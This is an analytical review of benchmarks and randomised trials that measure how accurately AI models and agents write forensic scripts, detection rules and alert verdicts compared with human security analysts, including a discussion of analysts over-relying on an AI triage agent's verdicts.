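Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues (2025), in *DFIR-Metric*, used the same NIST string-search material but counted these failures separately. They asked nine models for a self-contained Python script for each of about 500 tasks. The script had to print every matching file in a fixed format and mark it as live or deleted. Here are the results for four of the models:

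| Model | Correct | Failed to run | Ran but gave a wrong answer | Ran too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 309 | 195 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 217 | 292 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 16 | 493 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 268 | 13 | 229 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was probably the most dangerous of the four models, because 97% of its scripts ran to the end but only one of those returned a correct answer. If only crashes counted as failures, it would be the clear winner. DeepSeek V3 did slightly worse, with no correct scripts, but an investigator would have noticed almost every failure.

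Not all the wrong answers were silent errors that would mislead an investigator. A misplaced bracket or missing comma in the output counted as wrong even when the script had found the right file and a person could have read the result without trouble. The researchers don't report how many wrong answers were formatting errors like these. A fair test should either convert the output to the required format automatically or let the writer check the format before submitting.

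In the same study, GPT-4.1 correctly answered about 93% of 700 multiple-choice questions about forensics and incident response but wrote only one correct script. At least for these models and this kind of script, the multiple-choice scores that Casoria and colleagues relied on would have been useless for estimating how often a model's answer is correct.

Another part of the study used 150 puzzles modelled on competitions, with a scoring rule that would also suit human participants because it discourages guessing. A correct answer earned one point, a skipped question earned nothing and a wrong answer lost two points. GPT-4.1 solved 47 puzzles and GPT-4o solved 46, but GPT-4o scored higher because it skipped 18 and so gave fewer wrong answers.

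These results are out of date. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Cherif and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The first AutoDFBench study took each script from a single reply, so the model could not run the code, read the error message and try again. DFIR-Metric seems to have done the same. Current agents routinely run and correct their code, which should remove most of the scripts that failed to run. It won't necessarily remove the scripts that ran and returned the wrong files, because those produce no error message.

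Neither study gave the tasks to people. A forensic analyst who had to write a string-search script in one go, without running it, might also have failed most of the cases.

### AutoDFBench 1.0

*AutoDFBench 1.0* (Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues, December 2025) extended the framework from string search to five of NIST's test suites. It also scores the recovery of deleted files, file carving (rebuilding files from fragments), and work with the Windows registry and SQLite databases, which many phone apps use to store data. It has 63 test cases and 10,968 scenarios.

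| Suite | Scenarios | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| String search | 1,844 | The script returns the right numbered lines |
| Deleted files | 8,147 | Usually, the recovered file has its full set of blocks |
| File carving | 108 | The picture opens and at least 20% of its bytes match |
| Windows registry | 49 | The right entries with the right values |
| SQLite databases | 820 | The right settings, tables, rows or source file |

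The scenarios are less varied than their large total suggests. Almost three quarters are about deleted files, but each suite contributes a fifth of the overall score, so one registry scenario affects the result far more than one deleted file. The 20% threshold for pictures is lenient. The researchers chose it because every usable picture that one carving tool recovered had exceeded it, but a picture with most of its bytes wrong may lack the part that an investigation needs.

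The framework can score any tool that produces output in the right format, whether a person, a company or a model wrote it. So far, Wickramasekara and colleagues have reported only checks of the scoring. They submitted NIST's expected results for string search and received the expected perfect score of 1. The Sleuth Kit, an established forensic toolkit, also scored 1 on the basic deleted-file cases they gave it. This is the closest result to a baseline from an ordinary tool, but it covers only a few cases, and they report no scores for AI-written code to compare it with. NIST's reports on commercial tools don't provide a baseline either, because they mostly describe how a tool behaved and give no score.

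NIST supplies the registry test files without a list of what they contain, so the researchers extracted the contents with an open-source library called regipy and used the result as the answer key. Regipy therefore scored 1 on every case it could process. A second library, python-registry, scored about 0.95 on most cases, but 0.25 on a basic test of reading different data types and 0.004 on a manipulated file. Python-registry may have been wrong, or it may have read or formatted some entries differently from regipy, and the scores don't show which. A model that wrote its script with python-registry would lose marks in either case. Until somebody establishes the contents independently, the registry suite partly measures agreement with regipy.

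Several deleted-file cases also have incomplete answer keys. The framework does not record how long a tool takes, so it can't compare a model with an analyst who has half an hour, though the researchers reasonably consider accuracy more important than speed in forensics.

### Agents that query logs and run commands

Three benchmarks from 2026 are closer to a SOC's daily work, but they evaluate the investigation as a whole more than the code an agent writes during it.

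*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) contains 794 cases built at Amazon Web Services. The researchers took 129 patterns from past incidents, replayed variations of them in real cloud accounts, and kept the logs. There was an attack in 475 cases, and something harmless had set off the alert in the other 319. An agent queries the logs, decides whether the alert was real and reports what it found. Separately from the verdict, the researchers count the findings not already in the alert, so an agent gets no credit for restating it.

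Amazon's agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms, but it found 41.9% of the new facts that the security engineers had listed for the attack cases. An agent can therefore reach the right verdict while missing more than half of what a thorough investigation would find, and checking the verdict alone would not reveal any queries that returned too little.

A computer matches the agent's findings with the expected ones by word overlap, with a threshold of 42%. This agreed with human markers 91.3% of the time, but in tests of investigation code it could give credit for a time-zone mistake. "The attacker uploaded the file at 21:31" and "The attacker uploaded the file at 01:31" share six of their seven words. A mistake of this kind sent the New York team after its own customers.

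*SIR-Bench* reports that L2 analysts typically detect 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. These figures come from operational data, not from analysts who worked on its 794 cases, and real alerts may be easier or harder than those cases. The true human detection rate is also probably lower than the records suggest, because an attack that an analyst wrongly dismisses is recorded as a correct dismissal if nobody discovers the mistake. A lower human rate would favour the agent in the comparison, but the difference in cases could favour either side.

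The agent's lead also depends on how the two rates are weighted. Begimher and colleagues weight detection nine times as heavily as dismissing false alarms, which gives the agent a score of 0.94 and the analysts about 0.86. With equal weights, the agent would score 0.84 and the analysts between 0.77 and 0.85. The right weighting depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a wasted hour. Nine to one may be right for a bank, but a small SOC already overloaded with alerts could reasonably choose another ratio.

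In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) let agents do more of the technical work themselves. For each of 25 incidents, an agent gets network recordings, memory dumps, suspicious files or logs. It answers 229 questions across the incidents, and can run command-line tools and install new ones. Another 135 scenarios test whether it can tell real alerts from false ones. Of the 11 models tested, recent ones such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did much better than their predecessors, especially on complex tasks, but still had a lot of room for improvement.

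The scenarios come from websites that train security analysts, and many of these exercises have published solutions. To make memorised answers less useful, the researchers reworded the descriptions, removed company names and renamed the files. They also tested the models on exercises published after the models' training data ended, which is a stronger check against memorisation.

The researchers' rewording of the questions is just as useful for testing people. The original exercises often gave away part of the answer, for example by asking which address had carried out a port scan (a search for open entry points). The researchers instead asked whether there was any evidence of a port scan and, if so, from which address. An analyst or model can now answer "none", as in a real case.

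Jajodia and colleagues use a junior analyst's competence as their standard. Security professionals helped design and check the tasks, but their input only shows what a junior analyst should be able to do. It doesn't measure what junior analysts actually get right, and trainees use these platforms because they can't yet solve everything on them.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Hou and colleagues, June 2026) gave five models log lines to read directly instead of having them write queries. The lines came in chunks of 400 or 1,000, from 51 attack and harmless scenarios. The models had to determine whether an attack had taken place or find particular actions, such as data theft. In the basic test on data from a large public collection, all five models detected all five attacks, but they differed in how often they flagged harmless activity.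 GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of 145 harmless chunks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116.

This tests whether a model can interpret evidence that somebody has already found. For most of the public data, Anand and colleagues had already cut out the 20 seconds around the event. In New York, the hard part was finding the right 20 seconds, which were in a file dated the next day. A model could do very well on this test and still open the wrong file. The scores also compare the models' answers with the researchers' labels and don't account for analysts' error rates on the same chunks.

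An agent's verdict depends on its queries, its reading of the results and some luck. Researchers could use benchmarks like these to study investigation code by saving every query an agent ran and rerunning it on a copy of the logs with planted edge cases. *SIR-Bench* would suit this well because its incidents can already be replayed with different details.

### Rules written from a single email

Detection rules are easier to compare with human work because security companies keep large collections of rules that their own experts wrote. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) compares AI-written rules with human-written ones at Sublime Security, an email security company. The company's AI agent, ADÉ, writes rules that detect malicious emails.

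The researchers removed one expert rule at a time from the material ADÉ could consult. They then showed ADÉ a single malicious email that the rule would have caught and asked it to write a new rule. ADÉ could look at existing rules, test its drafts on old emails and revise them. The researchers ran the expert's rule and ADÉ's rule on about 45,000 emails that users had submitted for analysis over two weeks, with expert labels for the relevant ones. They list 18 expert rules as tested and give results for 11.

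Their accuracy score is the average of two shares. One is ordinary precision. The other is the share of flagged emails that were malicious and that no other rule had caught:

Score = ½ × (malicious / flagged + malicious and caught by no other rule / flagged)

By this measure, ADÉ scored higher on five rules, the experts scored higher on five, and they tied on one. In total, the 11 expert rules flagged malicious emails 3,345 times and harmless ones 66 times, while ADÉ's rules flagged malicious emails 740 times and harmless ones 16 times. About 98% of each side's alerts were correct, but ADÉ's rules flagged malicious emails less than a quarter as often.

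For fake voicemail messages, the expert's rule caught 304 malicious emails with 40 false alarms and scored 0.83, while ADÉ's rule caught six with no false alarms and scored 0.92. A manager who looked only at the scores would choose ADÉ's rule, even though it let 298 more malicious emails through. Bertiger and colleagues had a fair reason for not reporting a recall percentage, since nobody knows how many malicious emails all the rules missed, but the counts still show which of two rules caught more.

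ADÉ was sometimes less cautious than the experts. Its rule for emails impersonating the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase caught 116 malicious messages, compared with 33 for the experts' rule, but it also produced 16 false alarms, compared with 2 for theirs.

The second measure, brittleness, estimates how easily an attacker could avoid a rule. A rule that looks for an exact web address is brittle because the attacker only has to change the address. A rule about behaviour, such as a sender the company has never dealt with, is more robust. The researchers give points for robust patterns (R) and penalties for brittle ones (P), and convert the ratio to a scale from 0 to 100:

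Brittleness = 100 / (1 + e^(k(R/P − x₀)))

The constants k and x₀ set the scale's steepness and midpoint. ADÉ's rules averaged 69.1, nearly the same as the experts' 68.8. But the score is calculated from a rule's text. The researchers plan to alter the malicious emails to see which rules still catch them, but have not yet done so. If ADÉ's rules were as general as the experts', they would probably have caught more than they did.

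ADÉ's rules cost between $1.51 and $5.13 each. This is the price of one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts, at most three, that ADÉ needed to write a rule with valid syntax. The study gives no comparable cost for the experts, and ADÉ's figure excludes the time of the person who has to check and approve each rule.

Bertiger and colleagues call the comparison "apples to oranges" because ADÉ worked from one email and the experts from a large collection. The company also maintains the expert rules and can correct a rule after seeing what it misses, which makes them an unhurried baseline. A fair time-pressed baseline would have been easy to add by giving each expert one unfamiliar malicious email, the same search tools as ADÉ and perhaps 30 minutes. Experts under those conditions might also write narrow rules.

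Training data could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Sublime publishes its rules, so the model behind ADÉ may have seen a rule during training even though the researchers removed it from ADÉ's reference material. Testing only with rules written after the model's training data ended would avoid this problem. The low catch suggests ADÉ was not simply reproducing the experts' work, but doesn't rule out partial copying.

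### RulePilot and the disappearing test

*RulePilot* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that writes rules for Splunk, a widely used platform for searching logs and raising alerts. The agent breaks the task into steps, writes a simplified plan of the rule, and tests drafts on a live copy of Splunk.

Much of RulePilot's evaluation measures how closely the text of its rules resembles about 1,600 official Splunk rules. On one standard similarity score, RulePilot using GPT-4o got 43 out of 100, compared with 31 for GPT-4o alone. Similarity is a weak measure of correctness, because two rules that differ only in one field name can return completely different records, while two that look different can return the same ones. A model can also score higher by remembering the official rules, which are public. Memory probably can't explain RulePilot's advantage over GPT-4o alone, though,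 because both use the same model.

Running the rules is more informative. Wang and colleagues simulated 61 attack techniques and collected almost 230,000 log records. RulePilot's rules found every relevant record for some kinds of attack. They did worst on privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains more powerful access, finding only 21% of the relevant records. Rules written by GPT-4o alone found none of those records.

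The study also compares people with and without the tool, which is rare in this field. The participants were junior analysts (cybersecurity interns at a partner company) and computer science students with no security background. They had to write a rule to detect another form of privilege escalation, in which someone adds themselves to a user group in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls who can access what.

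The details are on a project page titled *user study*. It covers one task and gives one time and one rule for each combination of group and tools, but not the number of participants. The 23 minutes for students without RulePilot could be an average or a single person's time, so readers can't calculate how uncertain the difference is.

The page does print the four finished rules, and they deserve a closer look than their ratings.

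| Who wrote it | Minutes | The study's verdict | What the printed code appears to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | Invalid syntax and guessed field names | Fails to work as intended |
| Students with RulePilot | 3 | Correct | Never raises an alert |
| Junior analysts | 15 | Runs, but lacks filters and assumes certain field names | Flags people who add themselves to either of two administrator groups |
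| Junior analysts with RulePilot | 3 | Correct | Flags anyone who added exactly one person to a group |

Both RulePilot rules first mark each record in which the person making the change is also the person added. The next line summarises the records with Splunk's `stats` command, which keeps only the fields named in it. The mark isn't one of them, so it is lost.

The students' version of the rule then checks for the missing mark, so every case scores zero. Because the rule only reports cases that score above three, it will always return an empty result. The junior analysts' version drops that check and reports anyone who added exactly one person, including every administrator who has just given one new colleague access. It also misses an attacker who adds both themselves and an accomplice to the same group.

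This conclusion comes from reading the code, and someone should check it by running the rules on a few planted records. If it is right, both rules fail silently, with one missing everything and the other producing mostly false leads. The students' version passed a test run in Splunk, but a rule that always returns nothing would also run without an error. In the *user study*, an expert and an AI model judged the logic, and neither seems to have caught the problem.

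The junior analysts' unaided rule may then be the best of the four. It covers only two groups, but it checks whether people added themselves. The study marked it down for assuming standard field names, although both RulePilot rules assume the same names for the two people involved.

The gain in speed also looks smaller once adequate checking is included. Participants with RulePilot spent about two minutes pasting in the description and one minute reviewing the result and changing a field name, which was evidently not enough review. To check the rule, they would have had to run it on at least two records, one in which somebody adds themselves and one in which an administrator adds a colleague. Creating those records might take ten minutes. The students would still finish in well under 23 minutes, provided they then managed to repair the rule, but the junior analysts would have little or no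 advantage left.

### Adding a timed human arm to AutoDFBench

None of these studies shows how much more or less often a model makes mistakes than a person in the same situation. Suppose a current model's scripts are wrong in 30% of forensic tasks. Using the model would halve the number of errors if analysts working under the same conditions are wrong in 60% of those tasks, but triple it if they are wrong in 10%.

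AutoDFBench 1.0 would be a good place to obtain the missing number. It accepts results as a simple table, in a CSV file, so it can score a person's output in exactly the same way as a model's. Wickramasekara and colleagues already suggest using it to test the proficiency of practitioners. A first study could look like this:

| Part of the study | Suggested setting |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 24 cases from the string-search, deleted-file and SQLite suites, on new disk images |
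| People | 30 forensic analysts who write scripts at work, with four tasks each |
| Time | 15, 30 or 60 minutes, assigned at random |
| Tools | The same software and offline documentation for people and model, with no AI for the people |
| Answer | One final script, which the researchers also run on a hidden image |
| Result | Correct, silent error, visible error, crash or no submission |

The new disk images are necessary because NIST publishes its test data and the expected results. Copying the structure of a NIST case but changing the search words, file names and line numbers would make memorised answers useless. The researchers should leave out the deleted-file cases with incomplete answer keys, and should also leave out the registry suite until its answer key no longer depends on one library. They could include file carving later, with a stricter rule than 20% of the bytes.

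Analysts and the model should both be able to run their code and see error messages, but neither should learn whether the output is correct. A small program could start the clock when the analyst opens the case, save each version of the script, and check the output's format. The format check would help prevent a missing comma from causing a correct answer to be marked wrong, as happened in DFIR-Metric. The researchers should give the analysts and the model the same prompt, and report whether it was closer to the 105-word or the 418-word version.

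Thirty analysts with four tasks each would make 120 attempts, five per task. If the attempts are split equally among the three time limits, the writing would take at most 70 hours and cost at most $14,000 at $200 an hour, roughly what the Stanford study offered its experts. If the attempts were independent, 120 on each side would be enough to tell an error rate of 20% from one of 40%. The 40 attempts at each time limit would not be enough, so the study could show only roughly how errors change with the time allowed.

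For a little more money, each analyst could also receive one of the model's scripts for a task they have not seen, and decide whether to accept it, repair it or start again. This would measure V, the time to check the model's code, and c, the chance of catching an error, both of which were assumed in the budget calculations. Running The Sleuth Kit and other established tools on the same images would take almost no human time, and would show which cases don't need a new script because an existing tool solves them perfectly in, say, two minutes.

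The results would apply to disk forensics, but a SOC spends more of its time on log queries. Each suite in AutoDFBench is a separate module, so researchers could add a log suite without changing the rest. The edge cases suggested earlier for the New York web server could be its first test cases.

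## Randomised trials with security analysts

A timed baseline on forensic scripts would measure how often analysts make mistakes on their own. Testing whether they make fewer with an AI assistant requires an uplift trial, which gives the assistant to a randomly chosen group of analysts. Microsoft and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, have published such trials. The maker of the AI product ran or supported each one, and none of the trials required participants to write code.

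### Microsoft's Security Copilot trials

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials of Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security teams. Microsoft ran and published the trials. All participants worked in Defender XDR, Microsoft's product for investigating attacks, and a randomly chosen half also had Copilot. The researchers had loaded the system with two sample attacks. In one, an intruder spread ransomware through a network, and in the other, a fraudster used a hijacked mailbox to send fake business emails.

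In four timed tasks, participants wrote a summary of the incident, then answered multiple-choice questions about what the attacker's scripts did, what happened in the incident and how to respond. The first trial, in October 2023, had 149 novices with basic IT skills. The second, in December 2023 and January 2024, had 147 professionals who provided security services to large companies through a staffing agency. Of these, 110 had at least five years' experience and only nine had two years or less, so the second trial shows very little about L1 analysts.

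| | Professionals with Copilot | Professionals without | Novices with Copilot | Novices without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script analysis (out of 5) | 3.97 | 3.54 | 3.84 | 2.87 |
| Incident questions (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.15 | 3.59 | 2.88 |
| Response questions (out of 5) | 2.97 | 2.95 | 3.87 | 2.70 |
| All three (out of 15) | 9.74 | 9.07 | 9.67 | 7.15 |
| Key facts in the summary (out of 15) | 6.95 | 4.67 | 10.61 | 5.89 |

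Copilot helped novices on everything. Professionals' overall accuracy was 7% higher with Copilot. It clearly improved their script analysis (p = 0.01) and written summaries, but made almost no difference to the other two sets of questions. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment*, a promotional summary of the second trial, calls the results "astounding".

Script analysis is the task closest to investigation code, but participants only read scripts. The result suggests that an assistant can help an analyst understand code that somebody else wrote, which is part of checking it. The assistant may help less with code it wrote itself, because its explanation could repeat an error in the code, such as a wrong assumption about a log format.

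These trials tested a 2023 product, and AI models have improved greatly since. The trials' effect sizes are out of date, but Microsoft has kept using the same methods in newer trials.

### Estimating time at equal accuracy

Comparing speeds is difficult when one group is also more accurate, because people can finish faster by guessing. Edelman and colleagues therefore estimated how long the control group would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) gives the formula.

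Take an invented control group of ten people. Five work for 50 minutes and score 10 points, and five give up after 10 minutes with 4 points. The Copilot users average 45 minutes and 10 points. The control group averages 30 minutes, so on the raw times Copilot makes people 15 minutes slower. The equal-accuracy estimate goes like this:

1. Fit a straight line to the control group's times (T) and scores (A), T = α + β × A. Here the line is T = −16.7 + 6.67 × A, so each extra point goes with 6.67 more minutes.
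2. Put the Copilot users' average score into the line. For 10 points it gives 50 minutes.
3. Subtract the Copilot users' actual average time. The difference is 5 minutes, so Copilot users count as 10% faster.
4. Draw many new control groups at random from the original ten people, allowing repeats, and redo the calculation for each. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. This is called a bootstrap.

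The adjustment turns a slowdown into a saving. It is defensible, since ten minutes isn't how long the task takes, but it assumes that the people who gave up would have reached 10 points in 50 minutes, like the others. They may have given up because they would have needed two hours or would never have managed it, so statistically they are more like timeouts than fast workers.

The line also describes differences between people, but the estimate treats it as the effect of one person spending longer. Careful people may be slower and more accurate, while skilled people are often faster and more accurate, which flattens the line or makes it slope downwards. In Bono and Xu's trial, control participants who took longer on the multiple-choice questions scored lower, so the line implied that a more accurate control group would have needed less time. Copilot users came out 25% slower on those questions.

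A smaller problem is that Bono and Xu's bootstrap resamples only the control group and treats the Copilot users' average time and score as exact. This leaves out part of the uncertainty, so the p-values are probably too low.

For the Security Copilot trials, the method gave these results:

| Task | Professionals with Copilot | Novices with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Script analysis | 10.1% faster (p = 0.15) | 22.0% faster (p = 0.01) |
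| Incident questions | 20.5% faster (p = 0.01) | 16.7% faster (p = 0.04) |
| Incident summary | 46.2% faster (p < 0.01) | 28.5% faster (p = 0.07) |
| Response questions | 26.3% slower (p < 0.01) | 19.2% faster (p = 0.11) |
| All tasks | 23.1% faster (p < 0.01) | 25.9% faster (p < 0.01) |

The professionals' time saving on script analysis could easily be due to chance. Elsewhere in the same paper, Edelman and colleagues report a statistically significant saving of 14%, without explaining the difference.

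They attribute the slowdown on the response questions to loading time. Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open, and these questions were by far the shortest task. A SOC would have the same problem with quick log queries, because a fixed delay matters most when the work takes only a minute or two.

### How the design affected the results

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks closely linked to what Copilot can do. Copilot explains scripts well, and the test included questions about what certain scripts did. The researchers ask whether Copilot would be as good at "figuring out what needs figuring out". In the New York case, the analyst could have explained every line of the script and still not known that the evidence was in the next day's file.

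The professionals also worked in Defender XDR, with or without Copilot, and did not have the saved queries and other software they would use on a shift. The trial therefore compares Copilot with an unusually poor alternative. The missing tools could also have held the Copilot group back, so a SOC can't tell from the results what Copilot would add to its own setup.

Bono and Xu used a more realistic control group. They recruited 182 IT administrators through Upwork and let everyone use web search and other AI tools. A quarter of the control group said they had used some AI, mostly ChatGPT. Copilot users were still 35% more accurate, and 30% faster at equal accuracy. The administrators were troubleshooting logins and devices, so these results can't stand in for the missing figures on analysts, but they show that a trial can find an effect without taking people's tools away.

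Another weakness is that Edelman and colleagues excluded anyone who scored worse than random guessing, on the grounds that they had not made a good-faith effort. The exclusions seem to have differed from task to task, because the professionals' average scores with Copilot on the three tasks add up to 10.07, while their average overall score is 9.74. Removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. If more people gave up in the control group, removing them leaves a stronger control group, which makes Copilot's accuracy gain look smaller and its time saving look larger. An analyst who trusted several wrong answers from Copilot could also score below chance, and excluding that person would hide harm that the trial should detect.

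The exclusions did not remove everyone who gave up. Many novices without Copilot apparently guessed or left questions blank, which is quick. The researchers give this as a reason for adjusting the times.

The largest gains were in the written summaries, but these were also scored with the weakest measure. Security experts listed 15 key facts about the incident, and an AI model counted how many of them each summary contained. The model was not asked to look for unfounded claims, so a summary with seven true facts would score the same if it also named the wrong attacker. Copilot users could paste in Copilot's own summary, so the score partly measures how many of the listed facts Copilot mentions.

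The novices' summaries also contained more key facts than the professionals', both with Copilot (10.61 against 6.95) and without it (5.89 against 4.67). People with no security training probably didn't understand the attack better than professionals did. The professionals may have written shorter summaries, or the two trials may have differed in ways the paper doesn't describe. Either way, the number of key facts in a summary is a poor measure of how well someone investigated.

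### Savings people felt and savings researchers measured

Novices who used Copilot estimated that it saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group finished only 5 minutes later. Edelman and colleagues suggest that the users may have estimated how long they would have needed to do equally well alone. That is a reasonable reading of the question, and the 5-minute gap probably understates the time saved because so many control participants gave up.

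But most Copilot users in the IT administrators' trial also overestimated how much time it saved, and the comparison there already allowed for accuracy. Copilot saved about 18 minutes, but 64.5% of its users thought it had saved more than 20, and about 42% thought more than 30. METR's trial with software developers also found that people overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

Perhaps people mistake less effort for less time. In both Microsoft trials that measured perceived effort, Copilot users reported less than the control group did, and the administrators also found the work much less draining. Lower effort helps someone on a night shift, but it makes a staff survey a bad way to measure time. Case timestamps are easy to collect and don't depend on how anyone felt.

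### The Cloud Security Alliance study

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced in October the results of a study with Dropzone AI, which sells an AI agent that investigates alerts. Dropzone is a corporate member of the alliance and supported the project. According to the alliance, its own analysts handled the data and Dropzone had no influence on the content.

In July and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to investigate alerts with or without Dropzone's agent. Each person handled two already escalated alerts, one about unauthorised access to files on Amazon's cloud and the other about failed logins that suggested an attacker was trying stolen passwords. The control group used the monitoring products Amazon GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel, which is closer to normal SOC equipment than Microsoft's control group had.

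Analysts with the agent finished the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster, although they were using it for the first time. These figures are based on measured completion times.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) puts the improvement at 22–29%, which Dropzone AI describes as how much more likely analysts were to reach the correct conclusion. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy of 97% with AI and 86% without on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second, which are relative gains of about 13% and 5%. The two sets may come from different scoring rules, but they can't both be based on the share of analysts who were right.

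If the lower figures are that share, and the groups were about equal in size, the gain on the first alert is probably real (p ≈ 0.02), but the gain on the second could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). A manager deciding whether to buy the product should ask what each figure measures before using either.

The study also claims that AI protects analysts from fatigue, because the completeness of their work fell by 16% from the first alert to the second, compared with 29% in the control group. But the alerts were different, and the second may have been harder to document. Varying their order would separate the effect of fatigue from that of difficulty. According to Virtualization Review's figures, accuracy fell more in the AI group, by 12 percentage points compared with 5 in the control group.

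Both groups were about equally confident, but confidence can't show whether the AI users relied too much on the tool. Virtualization Review takes it as a sign that they didn't, yet in Allen and Parsons's experiment, sample queries roughly halved students' accuracy without lowering their confidence. To detect overreliance, researchers have to observe what people do when the tool is wrong.

### An agent that sorts reported emails

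Microsoft did watch for this in its next trial with analysts. Employees of large companies report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless, and analysts have to find the real attacks. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent reads the reports first, gives each email a verdict and explains it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a test of the agent with 167 outside security analysts. Bono works at Microsoft, so this is again a company's test of its own product.

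The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 (about 12%) were malicious. Each analyst classified 25 of them, using the same folder of evidence for each email as the other analysts. It included the email's text, its links, screenshots of the linked pages and cleaned attachments. The 52 people in the control group got the emails in random order, without help from the agent. For the other two groups, the agent sorted the queue, putting the emails it classified as malicious first. One of these groups, of 56 people, also saw the agent's verdicts and explanations. The other, of 59, didn't know that an AI was involved.

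The headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. Bono calculated this figure for the product's workflow, in which the agent closes every email it judges harmless and analysts see only the rest. Nobody in the trial worked this way. Analysts went through all 25 emails, and Bono combined their answers on the flagged ones with the agent's own verdicts on the others.

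For either group, the yield per analyst minute is:

(share of the emails read that are malicious × share of those the analyst recognises) / average minutes per email

About 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. Bono separated the two effects using the group that didn't know about the AI. When 12% of emails are malicious, a perfect agent that removes all the harmless ones raises the malicious share of the queue to 100%, more than eightfold, even if the analyst learns nothing from the agent.

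The size of the gain depends on how common attacks are and how good the agent is:

| Malicious emails | Agent's precision and recall | Attacks found per minute, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so the headline gain of 6.5 times reflects a perfect agent. But Bono says that 80% is close to what Microsoft has measured on large samples, so five times is a better estimate for a company where 12% of reports are malicious.

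Analysts in the trial who saw the agent's verdicts still had to look at every email. They took 50.5 minutes to get through the queue, compared with 56.9 for the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). They spent about 50% longer than the control group on each malicious email and slightly less time on each harmless one.

Accuracy depends on the same assumption about the agent. F1, which combines precision and recall, rises from 0.53 to 0.93 with a perfect agent and to 0.77 with an 80% agent. The gain with the 80% agent comes entirely from fewer false alarms, since the share of attacks found was lower than in the control group (70% against 79%).

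After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates that the share of attacks found was 4 percentage points lower with the agent than with manual work. The difference is not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the agent brings no loss of protection. The data can't support that conclusion, because the p-value of 0.50 implies a 95% interval from roughly 16 points worse to 8 points better, and one of the study's aims was to test whether the share would stay within 3 points of manual work.

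The human baseline also looks odd, because control analysts called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, which would be a poor result for a professional. The pay scheme may explain some of this. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, and were paid $35 or up to $85 depending on their rank in accuracy and speed. With those points, flagging an email gives a higher expected score whenever the chance that it's malicious is above 20%. The weighting reflects the real harm of a missed attack, but it also produces false alarms, which increase the agent's advantage in precision.

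### Accepting the agent's mistakes

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting an AI's output without checking it well enough to notice that it is wrong. Since the agent had made no mistakes on the sample, Bono had to create some. For example, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email that imitated a Microsoft 365 message to "not malicious" and gave it an explanation taken from a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained one attack labelled "not malicious" and one harmless email labelled "malicious". The group that saw the verdicts also knew that "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts about 95% of the time.

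| What the agent got wrong | Analysts who saw the verdict and missed the mistake | Control analysts who misjudged the same kind of email |
|---|---|---|
| It flagged a harmless email | 54% | 48% |
| It cleared a real attack | 46% | 17% |

Analysts checked emails the agent flagged as malicious about as carefully as they would have without it. They were less careful with emails it called safe, and missed nearly three times as many of the attacks among them as the control group, which saw no verdicts (p = 0.001). The order of the queue may explain part of this difference, because the attack the agent wrongly cleared was always among the emails it had put last. Comparing these analysts with the group that had the same order but no verdicts would show how much, but Bono reports only the comparison with the control group.

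Bono concludes that analysts add little by reviewing cleared emails, so the agent might as well close them. The numbers can support a different conclusion. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, of which 120 are malicious, and the agent has 80% precision and recall. It will clear 880 emails, including 24 attacks. With the miss rates and the times per harmless email from the trial, the choices are roughly these:

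| What happens to the 880 cleared emails | Attacks missed | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks at them | 24 | None |
| Analysts review them and see the verdict | 11 | 26 hours |
| Analysts review them without the verdict | 4 | 35 hours |

Few SOCs could spare 35 hours for this, so closing the emails without review may well be the right decision. But if analysts review any of them, even a random tenth, hiding the agent's verdict looks worth the extra time. The difference may be smaller in practice, because real attacks that fool the agent are probably also harder for people to spot than the planted ones.

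In investigation code, an empty result is the equivalent of a "not malicious" verdict. If analysts treat empty results from a model's code the way these analysts treated that verdict, they will accept the output of a script that opened the wrong day's log. Nobody seems to have tested this with code.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of practitioners' views on AI, found that SOC staff ranked over-reliance as a greater concern than hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. One practitioner said of the change in their work, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

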